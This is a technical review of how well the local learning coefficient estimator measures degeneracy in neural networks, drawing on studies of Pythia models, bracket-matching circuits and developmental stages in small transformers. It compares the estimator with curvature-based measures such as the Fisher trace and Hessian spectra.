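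Even if the correlation goes beyond shared growth, curvature alone could produce it. Setting the earlier formula for the loss from rounding, (Δ²/24)Tr(H), equal to ε, with a spacing Δ of about 2m/n_q, gives

critical n_q ≈ 2m√(Tr(H)/(24ε)).

So n_q grows with Tr(H), as λ̂ does when most curvatures are below the cutoff. A model with no flat directions would show the same pattern if its average curvature rose during training. The formula also implies that cutting the tolerance to a quarter doubles n_q, whether or not most directions are exactly flat. Evenly spaced rounding therefore can't measure λ, even if one varies ε, because it moves the weights along every direction at once and the curved directions determine how much the loss rises.

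A better test would hold the training step and the loss fixed. A researcher could train several models of one size on the same amount of text, varying the random seed or the optimizer, and compare those that reach the same loss. If λ̂ still predicted which models compress best, shared growth couldn't explain the relationship. λ̂ would also have to predict this better than Tr(H) and the size of the weights do to show that it measures more than curvature. With the existing checkpoints, a researcher could at least remove the common trend and check whether unusually large jumps in λ̂ between neighbouring checkpoints come with unusually large jumps in n_q.

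### Compressible without being degenerate

Finzi and colleagues give a more direct argument that small curvature is enough. They analyse a quantization scheme that first rotates the weights at random, which spreads out extreme values, and then rounds them one at a time, adjusting each for the errors already made. For N parameters and an acceptable rise in loss Q, they bound the number of bits per parameter by

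log₂(Tr(H^½)/√(NQ)) + ½ log₂ log(2N²/δ) − ½,

where Tr(H^½) is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues and δ is the chance that the bound fails. They assume that no eigenvalue is negative and, for illustration, that the weights lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue is 10,000 × k^(−5/3), a scaled-up version of the power law from the earlier comparison of three spectra. With Q = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and about 1 bit for one with ten billion. No eigenvalue is zero, so on a quadratic loss λ is exactly d/2 for both models. The larger model compresses better because a larger share of its curvatures are tiny.

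Finzi and colleagues expect real spectra to decay fast enough for this to work, but their measurements don't establish it. The spectra they show come from one model, Pythia-70M, and some have negative eigenvalues. To take square roots, they added c, the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, to every eigenvalue. Each of the many eigenvalues near zero then contributes about √c, so the sum of the square roots is at least roughly N√c. For a fixed c, this bound grows in proportion to N, which is the behaviour they hoped to rule out.

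Their quantization experiment compared one checkpoint from each of several Pythia models, rather than several checkpoints from one training run. Each checkpoint had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with a standard method called GPTQ, which raised the loss by a fraction of a nat, and by less in larger models. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantize properly. The results support the view that rounding harms larger models less, but they don't distinguish exact flatness from small curvature.

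They also bounded the information in the weights without using the loss landscape. If a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model while the sender transmits the training text, encoding each token with the current copy, the message is longer than it would have been with the final model. The excess length bounds the information that training put into the weights, and it equals the area between the training loss curve and its final value. For the Pythia models, the excess grew roughly as 600,000 × √N bits, so the information per parameter falls with model size.

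For Pythia-1B, the bound is about 19 bits per parameter, more than the 4 bits that direct quantization needs, so it is too loose to constrain λ much. A Bayesian learner's excess would be about λ log n. Setting the Pythia-1B figure equal to λ log n would give a λ of about 560 million, slightly above d/2.

### Measuring the volume directly

λ describes how the low-loss volume shrinks, so one could also try to measure that volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia-31M. They defined the neighbourhood of a checkpoint as the points that one can reach in a straight line without the Kullback–Leibler divergence K from the checkpoint's predictions exceeding a cutoff. They then estimated the probability that a random initialization of the model would land inside it.

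The method picks a random direction, uses binary search to find the distance r at which K reaches the cutoff, and repeats this for many directions. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d. For a cutoff of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 39 bits per parameter.

That is more than the 32 bits of an ordinary floating-point number. One reason may be that the probability depends on distance from the initialization as well as the neighbourhood's size, so weights that have grown far beyond their initial scale are very improbable. Another is that the method almost always underestimates the volume. A random direction has some component along every eigenvector, so r depends on the average curvature, while the true volume depends on the geometric mean. If half the curvatures are 1 and half are 10⁻⁶, the average is 0.5 and the geometric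 mean is 0.001, which makes the estimate too small by about 4.5 bits per parameter. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by favouring flatter directions, which they identified from the gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer keeps. This raised the estimate for Pythia-31M only modestly, and they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

They also varied the cutoff, which should reveal the exponent. The slope of log volume against log cutoff was consistent with d/2, about 15 million, as for a quadratic loss with no flat directions. They note that published LLC estimates are far below d/2. They suggest that the difference could arise because K is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian distribution of initial weights limits how much flat directions can contribute.

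A simpler explanation is that r is proportional to the square root of the cutoff whenever K rises quadratically along a line, which gives r^d a slope of d/2. This remains true if 99% of the directions are exactly flat, because a random line still has a component along the other 1%. The slope confirms that K is roughly quadratic along typical lines, but it would be d/2 for almost any λ.

The true exponent must be lower, given the text used to measure it. Scherlis and Belrose used 10,926 tokens, so at least 39,378 of the 50,304 rows in the model's input table had no effect on any prediction. Each row has 256 entries, so the loss on this text doesn't depend at all on about 10 million of the 30.5 million parameters. The exponent can therefore be at most about 10 million, and their method didn't detect the difference.

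The estimated volume fell quickly at the start of Pythia-31M's training and smoothly after that. This result has the same problem of shared growth as the compression results. The experiment on image classifiers is better controlled. It trained one network normally and another with an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. By the end, both had low training loss, but the second network generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume. Earlier in training, the second network had the larger volume, so the comparison depends on when the volumes are measured.

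Scherlis and Belrose propose using SGLD to get a more accurate volume, which would take a series of runs at different inverse temperatures. Let Z be the integral over parameters w of exp(−nβ[L(w) − L(w*)]) times a factor, with strength set by γ, that favors parameters near the checkpoint w*. For a fixed γ, log Z falls at rate λ̂ as log(nβ) increases, so integrating λ̂ over log(nβ) gives the decrease in log Z. The same runs would also show something that estimates at nβ = 30 alone can't, which is whether λ̂ settles at a constant value as nβ grows or keeps rising as the sampler resolves smaller curvatures.

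## Testing the estimates against curvature and a known circuit

An estimate in the hundreds, or one that rises as a model gets harder to compress, could come from curvature alone. Testing this requires computing what curvature predicts and checking whether it accounts for the whole estimate. Ji and colleagues did this for Pythia-1B. They treated its 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs as 144 separate components and measured the landscape around each one at all 154 released checkpoints. They also used experiments that involve no geometry to identify which components carry out one task, so they could check whether the geometry corresponds to what the components do.

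### A circuit found without geometry

The task is bracket matching. Each test string contains four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, and the score covers only the positions where the next token is a closing bracket. The main batch has 128 strings and 5,475 such positions. A program can solve the task with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last entry when a bracket closes. The last entry on the list is always the type that must close next. Every quantity in this algorithm has a known value at every position, so researchers can look for it inside the model.

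Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. At the end of training, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

To find the components responsible, Ji and colleagues set one component's output to zero at a time (zero-ablation) and measured how much the predictions changed. They also trained probes (linear maps that predict a quantity such as nesting depth from the residual stream) and altered the signals passing between particular components. They found a circuit of 26 components in five stages, which encode the current bracket, update the stack, read the required type, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. The best evidence for the circuit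 is that, on new strings, removing the 24 directions that represent the stack from the outputs of eight components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

### Keeping the draws where predictions survive

Ji and colleagues first checked how far the usual sampler, SGLD, moves the weights. They ran it with a public library's standard settings (γ = 100, nβ = 636) on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints. After 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the weights had typically moved by three times their usual size, and with steps of 10⁻⁴, by seven times. No chain ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions, and nearly all the estimates were negative.

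Almost all of this movement comes from the added noise, so raising nβ to 1,700 didn't reduce it. A stronger pull does reduce it, but limiting the displacement to a twentieth of a typical weight takes a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient hardly affects the chain, so the samples reflect the pull and not the landscape. The objection therefore holds at ordinary inverse temperatures. Raising nβ in proportion to γ would shrink the whole distribution without changing the cutoff γ/(nβ), but this is hard in practice. When Ji and colleagues tried high inverse temperatures with a more careful sampler on seven components, the chains failed their convergence checks at an nβ of 100,000 or more.

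A separate SGLD sweep, with much weaker settings, confirms a suspicion about the Pythia estimates in the previous section. At the final checkpoint, the whole model's loss on closing brackets was 1.4 nats, while the draws averaged 10.6. With the loss gradient switched off, they averaged 11.6. When draws are this bad at every checkpoint, λ̂ depends mostly on the checkpoint's own loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with that loss. The relationship is weaker later in training. From step 2,000 on, assuming the draws always have the same loss explains only about half of the variation in the estimate.

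For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues replaced the chains with draws confined to a prediction-preserving region. A displacement lies inside the region if it meets four conditions:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence K from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The cross-entropy changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

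The first three conditions must hold both at the closing brackets and over all positions, and all four must also hold at half and a quarter of the displacement. The draws for each component are 128 random Gaussian directions, each taken with both signs. The radius r sets how far a typical weight moves, as a fraction of its usual size. At r = 0.025, almost every draw lies inside the region. At r = 0.1, all the draws lie inside it for 88.5% of the component–checkpoint pairs tested, and at r = 0.2, this falls to 52%.

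On each draw u, Ji and colleagues computed both the true K(u) and its quadratic approximation ½uᵀFu, where F is the component's Fisher matrix. They then formed an LLC estimate from each. Because both estimates use the same draws, any difference between them comes from the shape of the loss beyond curvature. Averaging over u and −u cancels the cubic term, so the first term that can remain is quartic:

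average K at radius r ≈ Ar² + Br⁴,

where A is half the Fisher trace. Taking the average at r and subtracting four times the average at r/2 removes A and leaves ¾Br⁴. For the loss ½u² + cu⁴, for example, A is ½ and B is 3c.

### How much lies beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues write the inverse temperature as τ and the localization strength as 1/r². The cutoff is then 1/(τr²), so a larger τr² resolves weaker curvatures. Reweighting random draws works only when τr² is low. For higher values, they drew displacements from the Gaussian distribution that the quadratic loss would produce and evaluated the true loss there. They did this for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At τr² = 10⁴, the quartic correction had a median of 0.032% of the estimate and was below 0.33% in 90% of cases.

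At a fixed τr², that share grows with r². The 0.032% comes from r = 0.0125, where a typical weight moves by about 1% of its size. At τr² = 10³, doubling the radius raised the share from 0.019% to 0.076%, as expected. Scaling the 0.032% up to r = 0.1, where most draws still preserve the predictions, gives about 2%. This is a fairer number, because any loss with some ordinary curvature looks quadratic at a small enough radius. The terms beyond curvature become large at larger radii. At r = 0.4 and step 2,000, they raised the estimate for the layer-2 MLP by 44%, though those draws had left the region.

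A small quartic correction also doesn't imply that quartic directions are rare. Suppose that a million of a head's 2.1 million directions had no curvature and a loss of 10⁻⁸u⁴ each. Together they would give B = 0.03, which is about what Ji and colleagues measured for heads at the end of training. At the settings of the headline result, they would add 0.05 to an estimate of about 140, or 0.03%. The measurements are as consistent with this case as with a purely quadratic loss, yet these directions would contribute 250,000 to the true λ. They would show up in the estimate only once τr² reached about 10¹². The result does exclude quartic directions steep enough to matter at the resolution of the measurement.

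A separate problem is that the quadratic part does not settle on a value as the cutoff falls. Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum of all 144 components at every checkpoint, using four random vectors and 32 Lanczos steps. The spectrum has no gap, so the number of directions above the cutoff keeps growing. The table applies their median figures for the final checkpoint to a head with A = 0.05, a typical value.

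| τr² | Growth from the row above | λ̂ for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | | 4 |
| 10³ | 6.7-fold | 29 |
| 10⁴ | 4.8-fold | 140 |
| 10⁵ | 3.9-fold | 540 |
| 10⁶ | 4.0-fold | 2,200 |
| 10⁷ | 6.7-fold | 14,000 |
| 10⁸ | 8.4-fold | 120,000 |

The estimate grows roughly as (τr²)^0.6 when τr² is between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster above that. It would stop growing if it had reached λ. Depending on τr², any value from 4 to 120,000 is a correct answer for the same head at the same checkpoint. The upper limit, half the number of parameters, is about a million.

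The estimates in the upper rows of the table are more reliable than those in the lower rows. The direct Gaussian draws reproduced the estimate at τr² = 10⁴ to within 10% in 99% of cases, but there is no comparable check at higher values of τr². By the rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, 32 Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a thousandth of the largest, and stopping early makes the count too high. Close agreement among the four random vectors doesn't rule out this error, because stopping early biases all of them in the same direction. The acceleration at the end of the table could therefore be partly an artefact.

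A spectrum without a gap can still contain zeros. The free changes of basis inside a head give it 102,464 exactly flat directions, about 5% of its parameters. The MLPs must have far more on this text. A component can affect the prediction at a position only through the final hidden vector, which has 2,048 entries, so 5,475 scored positions can constrain at most 11.2 million of an MLP's 33.6 million directions. The layer-0 MLP is an extreme case because its input depends only on the current token. The strings contain about a dozen different tokens, so all but about 25,000 of its eigenvalues must be zero. These zeros come from the architecture and the choice of text, and they are not visible in the smooth growth of the median count.

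### Whether the geometry follows the circuit

If a component matters more to the model's predictions, removing it should change them more, and disturbing its weights should raise the loss faster. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the 144 components fairly similarly to zero-ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. But these estimates used τr² = 10, a setting at which λ̂ is little more than a multiple of the Fisher trace (rank correlation 0.997), so curvature explains the agreement with ablation.

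On natural text containing brackets, the correlation with zero-ablation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for such text, and the circuit they did identify matters less there. Removing the directions that encode the answer lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on the synthetic strings and 7 on natural text. The natural sample is also small, with 177 scored positions. Shrinking a component's output by only 1% still gave a correlation of just 0.19, so full removal does not explain the drop.

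The correlations depend almost as much on how the weights are scaled as on the text. When Ji and colleagues moved every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text, compared with 0.64 and 0.16 when they moved each weight in proportion to its matrix's typical size. The correlation is lower on natural text under both conventions, but neither 0.64 nor 0.16 is a property of the model alone.

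Ji and colleagues followed components over training by correlating changes between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives median rank correlations with changes in the effect of zero-ablation.

| Measurement | Own effect, all components | Own effect, 26 in the circuit | Own effect, 118 others | Median effect across the model |
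|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Curvature along output scaling | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace correlates positively with causal effect for 97% of the components, and the correlation reappears on a fresh batch of strings. But a component's trace correlates almost as strongly with the median effect across the model as with the component's own effect (last column), so much of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Ji and colleagues still found some component-specific signal, because for 82% of components the trace correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's.

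The count of constrained directions is conceptually closer to λ and more specific to each component. Yet it hardly tracks the growth of the circuit's own components, which a researcher would most want to follow. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grow by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. For example, suppose a one-parameter model's output is sθ plus noise of variance 1, and θ = 1 at the checkpoint. Then λ is ½ for every positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, so increasing s makes the parameter more important without raising λ.

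The correlations in the bottom row are less informative than their size suggests, because scaling down a component's output is a mild form of ablation. They mainly confirm that a small reduction predicts the effect of complete removal.

Much of the change in a component's Fisher trace comes from other parts of the model. By mixing weights from different checkpoints, Ji and colleagues attributed 21% of the change to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier parts of the model and 44% to the rest, mostly later layers. The direction of change can also depend on the units. The trace of the layer-11 MLP fell almost sevenfold over training in fixed units, but rose almost sixfold in units of each checkpoint's own weights.

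Fisher traces can also miss the joint effect of components that do the same job. The eight heads in layer 0 compensate for one another. At step 32,000, zeroing them one at a time lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one by a total of 0.08 logits, while zeroing all eight together lowered it by 2.80. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

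Terms beyond curvature had one weak link with the circuit. For 43 pairs of circuit components, Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component alters the model's response to the other, an effect the Fisher matrix can't capture. On three fresh batches, this measure had a median correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the part of the effect of ablating both components that their separate effects don't explain, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The link concerns interaction rather than degeneracy, since models with the same λ can have any amount of interaction.

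The one advantage of the far-ranging SGLD estimates over the confined measurements was that they rose along with the model's internal representation of how far back the unclosed bracket is, with a median correlation of 0.46. Between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the two may just share a slow trend.

### Whether degeneracy is more than small curvature

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) states the strong form of the claim, that counting flat directions can't account for the degeneracy of deep networks. Its example is the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Each point on the line has one flat direction, so λ is ½. The origin is an isolated minimum, so counting flat directions would give it λ = 1 and make it seem less degenerate than the line. But the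 loss near the origin rises with the eighth power of the distance, so λ there is ¼, and a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the origin.

This claim is about the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, so no finite measurement can refute it. With the million hypothetical quartic directions, for example, a critic can find only small curvatures at any resolution that a sampler reaches, and a defender can reply that the exponent appears at a smaller tolerance.

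In the limit, the defender's case is weaker than this suggests, at least for K. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is exactly half the rank of the Fisher matrix if the number of independent ways the parameters can change the predictions stays constant near the checkpoint. In a network made of analytic functions, such as Pythia's, that number is constant around almost every setting of the weights, and the exceptions have zero volume. So unless training lands exactly on an exception, a perfect Fisher spectrum would determine the λ of K. Training can still end near an exception, where the loss looks quartic at coarse tolerances and quadratic at fine ones, like c²w² + w⁴. That effect can be measured, and inside the prediction-preserving region the measured excess over curvature reached about a tenth of the estimate. The argument doesn't extend to cross-entropy, because training minimizes that loss,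 and its minima may lie on the exceptional set far more often than chance would suggest.

For single components of Pythia-1B, inside the region, the evidence is against the practical claim that λ̂ gives researchers information that curvature doesn't. Hessian-vector products give the same number without a sampler, and at low τr² the trace is enough. This weakens the case that researchers need singular learning theory's estimator to see the degeneracy, but it doesn't make the model regular. A low-rank Fisher matrix is also a form of degeneracy, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses the rank of the Hessian itself to measure effective dimension in singular models.

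One could also look for higher-order degeneracy directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes moving the weights along one chosen direction and fitting the power p with which K rises. The power is ordinarily 2, and a direction with a higher power contributes 1/p to λ instead of ½. The direction must be chosen well, because a random one always has some component along the curved directions. The fitted power can also give the wrong contribution. For example, the loss (y + x²)² rises as the fourth power along a straight step in x, but λ is still ½ because the loss is constant along the curve y = −x².

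### The reply from singular learning theory

The best defense of the estimates is that they measure something other than λ. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, ordered from strong to weak. For example, a frequent pair of tokens is a stronger pattern than a rare pair. They prove that, under certain conditions, deleting the weak patterns from the data hardly changes λ̂. The estimate then describes a coarser loss that contains only the stronger patterns, and the inverse temperature sets how coarse that loss is. This would also help explain why estimates behave sensibly at checkpoints that aren't minima, since a checkpoint could be a minimum for the patterns it has learned.

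On this view, the steady growth in the table is expected, because a finer setting picks up rarer patterns. Draws that leave the prediction-preserving region may not be a fault either, because a coarse description is supposed to treat two models as equivalent when they differ only on rare patterns, and a limit of 0.02 nats rules out most such differences. The large excess over curvature at r = 0.4, which for some MLPs peaked while the circuit was forming, is also the sort of signal one would expect. But this view doesn't justify draws with a loss of 10 nats, which have lost the common patterns as well as the rare ones.

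The theorem behind the reply also requires every curvature in the region that the chain explores to be smaller than γ/(nβ), which is 30 at the settings that Chen and Murfet report for Pythia-6.9B. They had found no measured spectra for large transformers and wrote that the condition would be unrealistic if curvatures were orders of magnitude larger. Finzi and colleagues have since found eigenvalues of roughly 20,000 in Pythia-70M. Even where the condition holds, each direction adds less than ¼ to λ̂ on a quadratic loss, and λ̂ is within a factor of two of a fixed multiple of the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of the curvatures.

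Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, recovered the known values of λ for deep linear networks. Defenders can also cite this result, but it doesn't show that the sampler can detect anything beyond curvature, because counting the nonzero curvatures at a typical minimum of these networks gives the right λ too.

The strongest reasons to doubt the negative result are the study's own limits. It covers one model, one synthetic task and, for most measurements, one batch of 128 strings. It uses K, so it can't rule out higher-order degeneracy in the training loss. Most importantly, it moves one component at a time, which would hide degeneracy like that of u²v². A transformer has many products of this kind, in which a later component takes an earlier one's output as input. The closest the study comes to testing for this is its joint estimate for the eight layer-0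 heads, which was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. Coupling through the Fisher matrix alone predicts a shortfall, so curvature could explain even this result. But those heads are all in the same layer, so none of them takes another's output as input.

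## Following a model's development with these measurements

Researchers in developmental interpretability measure many checkpoints from a training run to find out when and where structure forms inside the network. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers treat the optimizer as if it were a Bayesian learner, use singular learning theory to predict how such a learner would develop, and test the predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. The main advantage is that they can measure the loss landscape without knowing what the model is learning. If λ̂ changes direction at some checkpoint, they can then look for structure forming around that point in training.

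### What the estimate has to get right

Some conclusions require the actual value of λ, such as a prediction that a Bayesian learner would switch from one solution to another after a certain amount of data. Suppose the second solution has a loss lower by 0.001 nats and a λ higher by 1,000. By the free-energy formula, the learner switches when 0.001n equals 1,000 log n, which happens at about 17 million observations. If the estimator returned a difference of 100 instead of 1,000, the predicted switch would come at 1.4 million. Claims about how many bits or effective parameters a new structure takes up also require λ, and estimates that depend on the cutoff can't support them.

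Other conclusions, such as the date of a turning point or the claim that two attention heads develop differently, need only reliable changes in λ̂. If λ̂ were the same steadily increasing function of λ at every checkpoint, both would turn at the same steps. But even a small drift in the distortion during training can hide a turning point. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, λ̂ fell by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. A distortion that grew by 6 every time the step count grew by a factor of e would have hidden that fall. For comparison, λ̂ itself grew by about 11 per factor of e in the stage just before.

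### Stages in two small transformers

The language model has two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on regression problems. Each problem is a list of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must infer the rule from these examples to predict the next output. Using information in the prompt this way is called in-context learning.

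To divide each run into stages, they smoothed the curve of λ̂ and took its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They put a boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or where it came closest to zero and fell below a set tolerance. They acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the tolerance. At a true turning point, the slope is zero whether measured per step or per unit of log time. But at the first and last boundaries in the language model, λ̂ was still rising and had only slowed down, so these boundaries depend on the tolerance.

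| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | Change in the draws' loss | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 | Learns common longer sequences and uses position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 | Induction heads form |
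| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 | Nothing found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 | Learns the best guess that ignores the list |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 | Many normalization weights go to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 | Nothing found |

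(LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in the layer below.)

After finding the boundaries, the researchers looked for accompanying changes in behaviour and structure. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest near the end of the stage, when the score was 0.3 nats from the best possible. For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero. This made almost no difference before the boundary but worsened the model's performance after it. For LM3 and LM4, they measured how strongly attention heads attended to the previous token, or to the token's earlier occurrence, on random sequences. In-context learning, measured as the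 loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, improved as the induction heads formed.

The stages cover all of training, so every change falls inside one of them. A match is informative only when a change begins or ends at a stage boundary, like the two at step 900. Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, which is good evidence that the stages aren't noise.

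It is less clear that the stages reflect degeneracy. The column for the draws' loss follows from the definition of λ̂. The change in the draws' loss is the change in λ̂ divided by nβ (21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model), plus the change in the checkpoint's loss, assuming the test loss matches the loss in the sampler. In LR1, LR2 and LM4, the draws had about the same loss at the end of the stage as at the start. λ̂ rose by almost exactly nβ times the improvement in the checkpoint's loss, so over those stages it added nothing to what the loss curve showed. An untrained model is hard to make worse, so λ̂ should start near zero. If it did, the draws at the end of LR2 predicted about as badly as the untrained network.

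The language model's draws were probably no better. In the repeat runs λ̂ is around 100, which means the draws' loss is about 4.6 nats higher than the checkpoints' loss. The checkpoints' loss is between 3 and 5 nats, so the draws' loss is roughly 7.6 to 9.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among this model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5 nats.

The stages where λ̂ fell are more interesting, because the checkpoint's loss was also falling, which on its own would have pushed λ̂ up. In LR4 the loss at the draws fell by 0.71 while the checkpoint's loss fell by only 0.05, so displacing the weights raised the loss much less at the end of the stage than at the start. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this happened partly because many normalization weights had gone to zero, which makes the output insensitive to the parameters that feed into them. If so, the fall in λ̂ would reflect real degeneracy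 with a known cause. They have no such explanation for the small fall in LM3.

In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue fell from about step 20,000 while λ̂ was still rising, and they revealed only one of the four boundaries. This is the best evidence in the study that λ̂ isn't just another measure of the trace. But both curvature measures depend mostly on the sharpest directions, while λ̂ doesn't. The fair comparison is with half the effective dimension at the sampler's cutoff, γ/(nβ), which was about 0.2. The effective dimension could rise while the trace fell if a few sharp directions became flatter and many weak ones became sharper.

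### Single heads and single kinds of text

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of language model in more detail. In a weight-refined estimate, the sampler varies the weights of one head and holds the rest fixed. A data-refined estimate computes the loss on a different body of text. Combining the two can measure, for instance, how tightly code constrains a particular head.

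They first sorted the model's 16 heads by function. Two attended to the previous token, one to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mainly hurt predictions of common sequences of three or four tokens. They then ran a standard clustering algorithm on the shapes of the heads' λ̂ curves over training, and the resulting groups matched these types. In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher final λ̂ had memorized more sequences.

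The researchers also used λ̂ to predict how the two induction heads differ. The heads ended training with almost the same λ̂ on general text but clearly different values on code, so the researchers predicted that the head with the higher value on code specialized in patterns common there. They then removed each head and looked at which of the model's predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher value, those examples had more punctuation and syntax, as predicted. Inspecting examples leaves room for judgement, but they could have contradicted the prediction.

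The refined estimates also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit. They used a one-layer model to generate text that contained only simple patterns, and estimated how tightly this text constrained each head. From the third stage on, the estimates for the first layer's multigram heads fell, although those heads still mattered for predicting sequences. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads had stopped storing simple sequences and begun to support the second layer. To test this, they removed these heads only from the input of one bracket-matching head above them. This started to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they expected, but had little effect on unnested brackets by the end of training.

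This is stronger evidence than a match in timing, because the intervention doesn't use the estimates. It supports using λ̂ to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the values are accurate, and Wang and colleagues say they trust only the ordering of the estimates. They also found that the Hessian's trace partly separates the types of head and detects two of the stage boundaries, but its curves are noisier than λ̂'s and often have no clear peak.

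Their attempt to count large Hessian eigenvalues was inconclusive. In one version they used three samples of text and counted eigenvalues above 500. Hoogland and colleagues' settings imply a cutoff of about 5 for this kind of model, so the count left out most of the directions that could affect λ̂. Wang and colleagues also estimate that the largest eigenvalue reaches about 5,000 during training. Plain SGLD with Hoogland and colleagues' step size becomes unstable for eigenvalues above about 180, so the chains can't have been sampling a quadratic basin along the sharpest directions.

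A small experiment from 2026 shows that a single run can mislead. It used 20 runs, with identical settings, of the toy network from earlier that squeezes several features into two dimensions. The event of interest was a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights from about 1.8 to 2, and only about a quarter of the runs had a clean one. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at random points of the same run, but the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700. When the data were dense enough that no jump occurred, λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training as in the usual setting. The factor of three isn't very meaningful, since changing the data also changes the scale of the loss. Still, λ̂ can move a lot when no circuit is forming, and an event that it does mark may not be the one a researcher cares about.

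### Why larger models show no such stages

The curves that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for Pythia models above 70 million parameters are smooth, and most only rise. Pythia-1.4B nevertheless seems to change quickly early in training, which is some evidence against the explanation that large models don't develop in stages. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes how a model's hidden state moves from layer to layer and distinguishes a "drifting" phase from a "working" one. Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, two measures of this movement both jump between steps 256 and 512 and otherwise stay roughly level, except that one of them, the share of states in the working phase, is also high before training, apparently by accident. There are no checkpoints between those two steps, so the change could have been gradual over the 256 steps.

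Ji and colleagues found a change at a similar time in Pythia-1B using a different measurement. The fourth-order part of the loss, relative to the curvature, peaked between steps 128 and 512 and then declined. Both changes come before step 2,000, where the published λ̂ estimates for the Pythia models begin, though neither result concerns λ̂ itself. Induction heads may also mostly form before then. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first studied them. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the same token counts would fall between steps 1,200 and 2,400.

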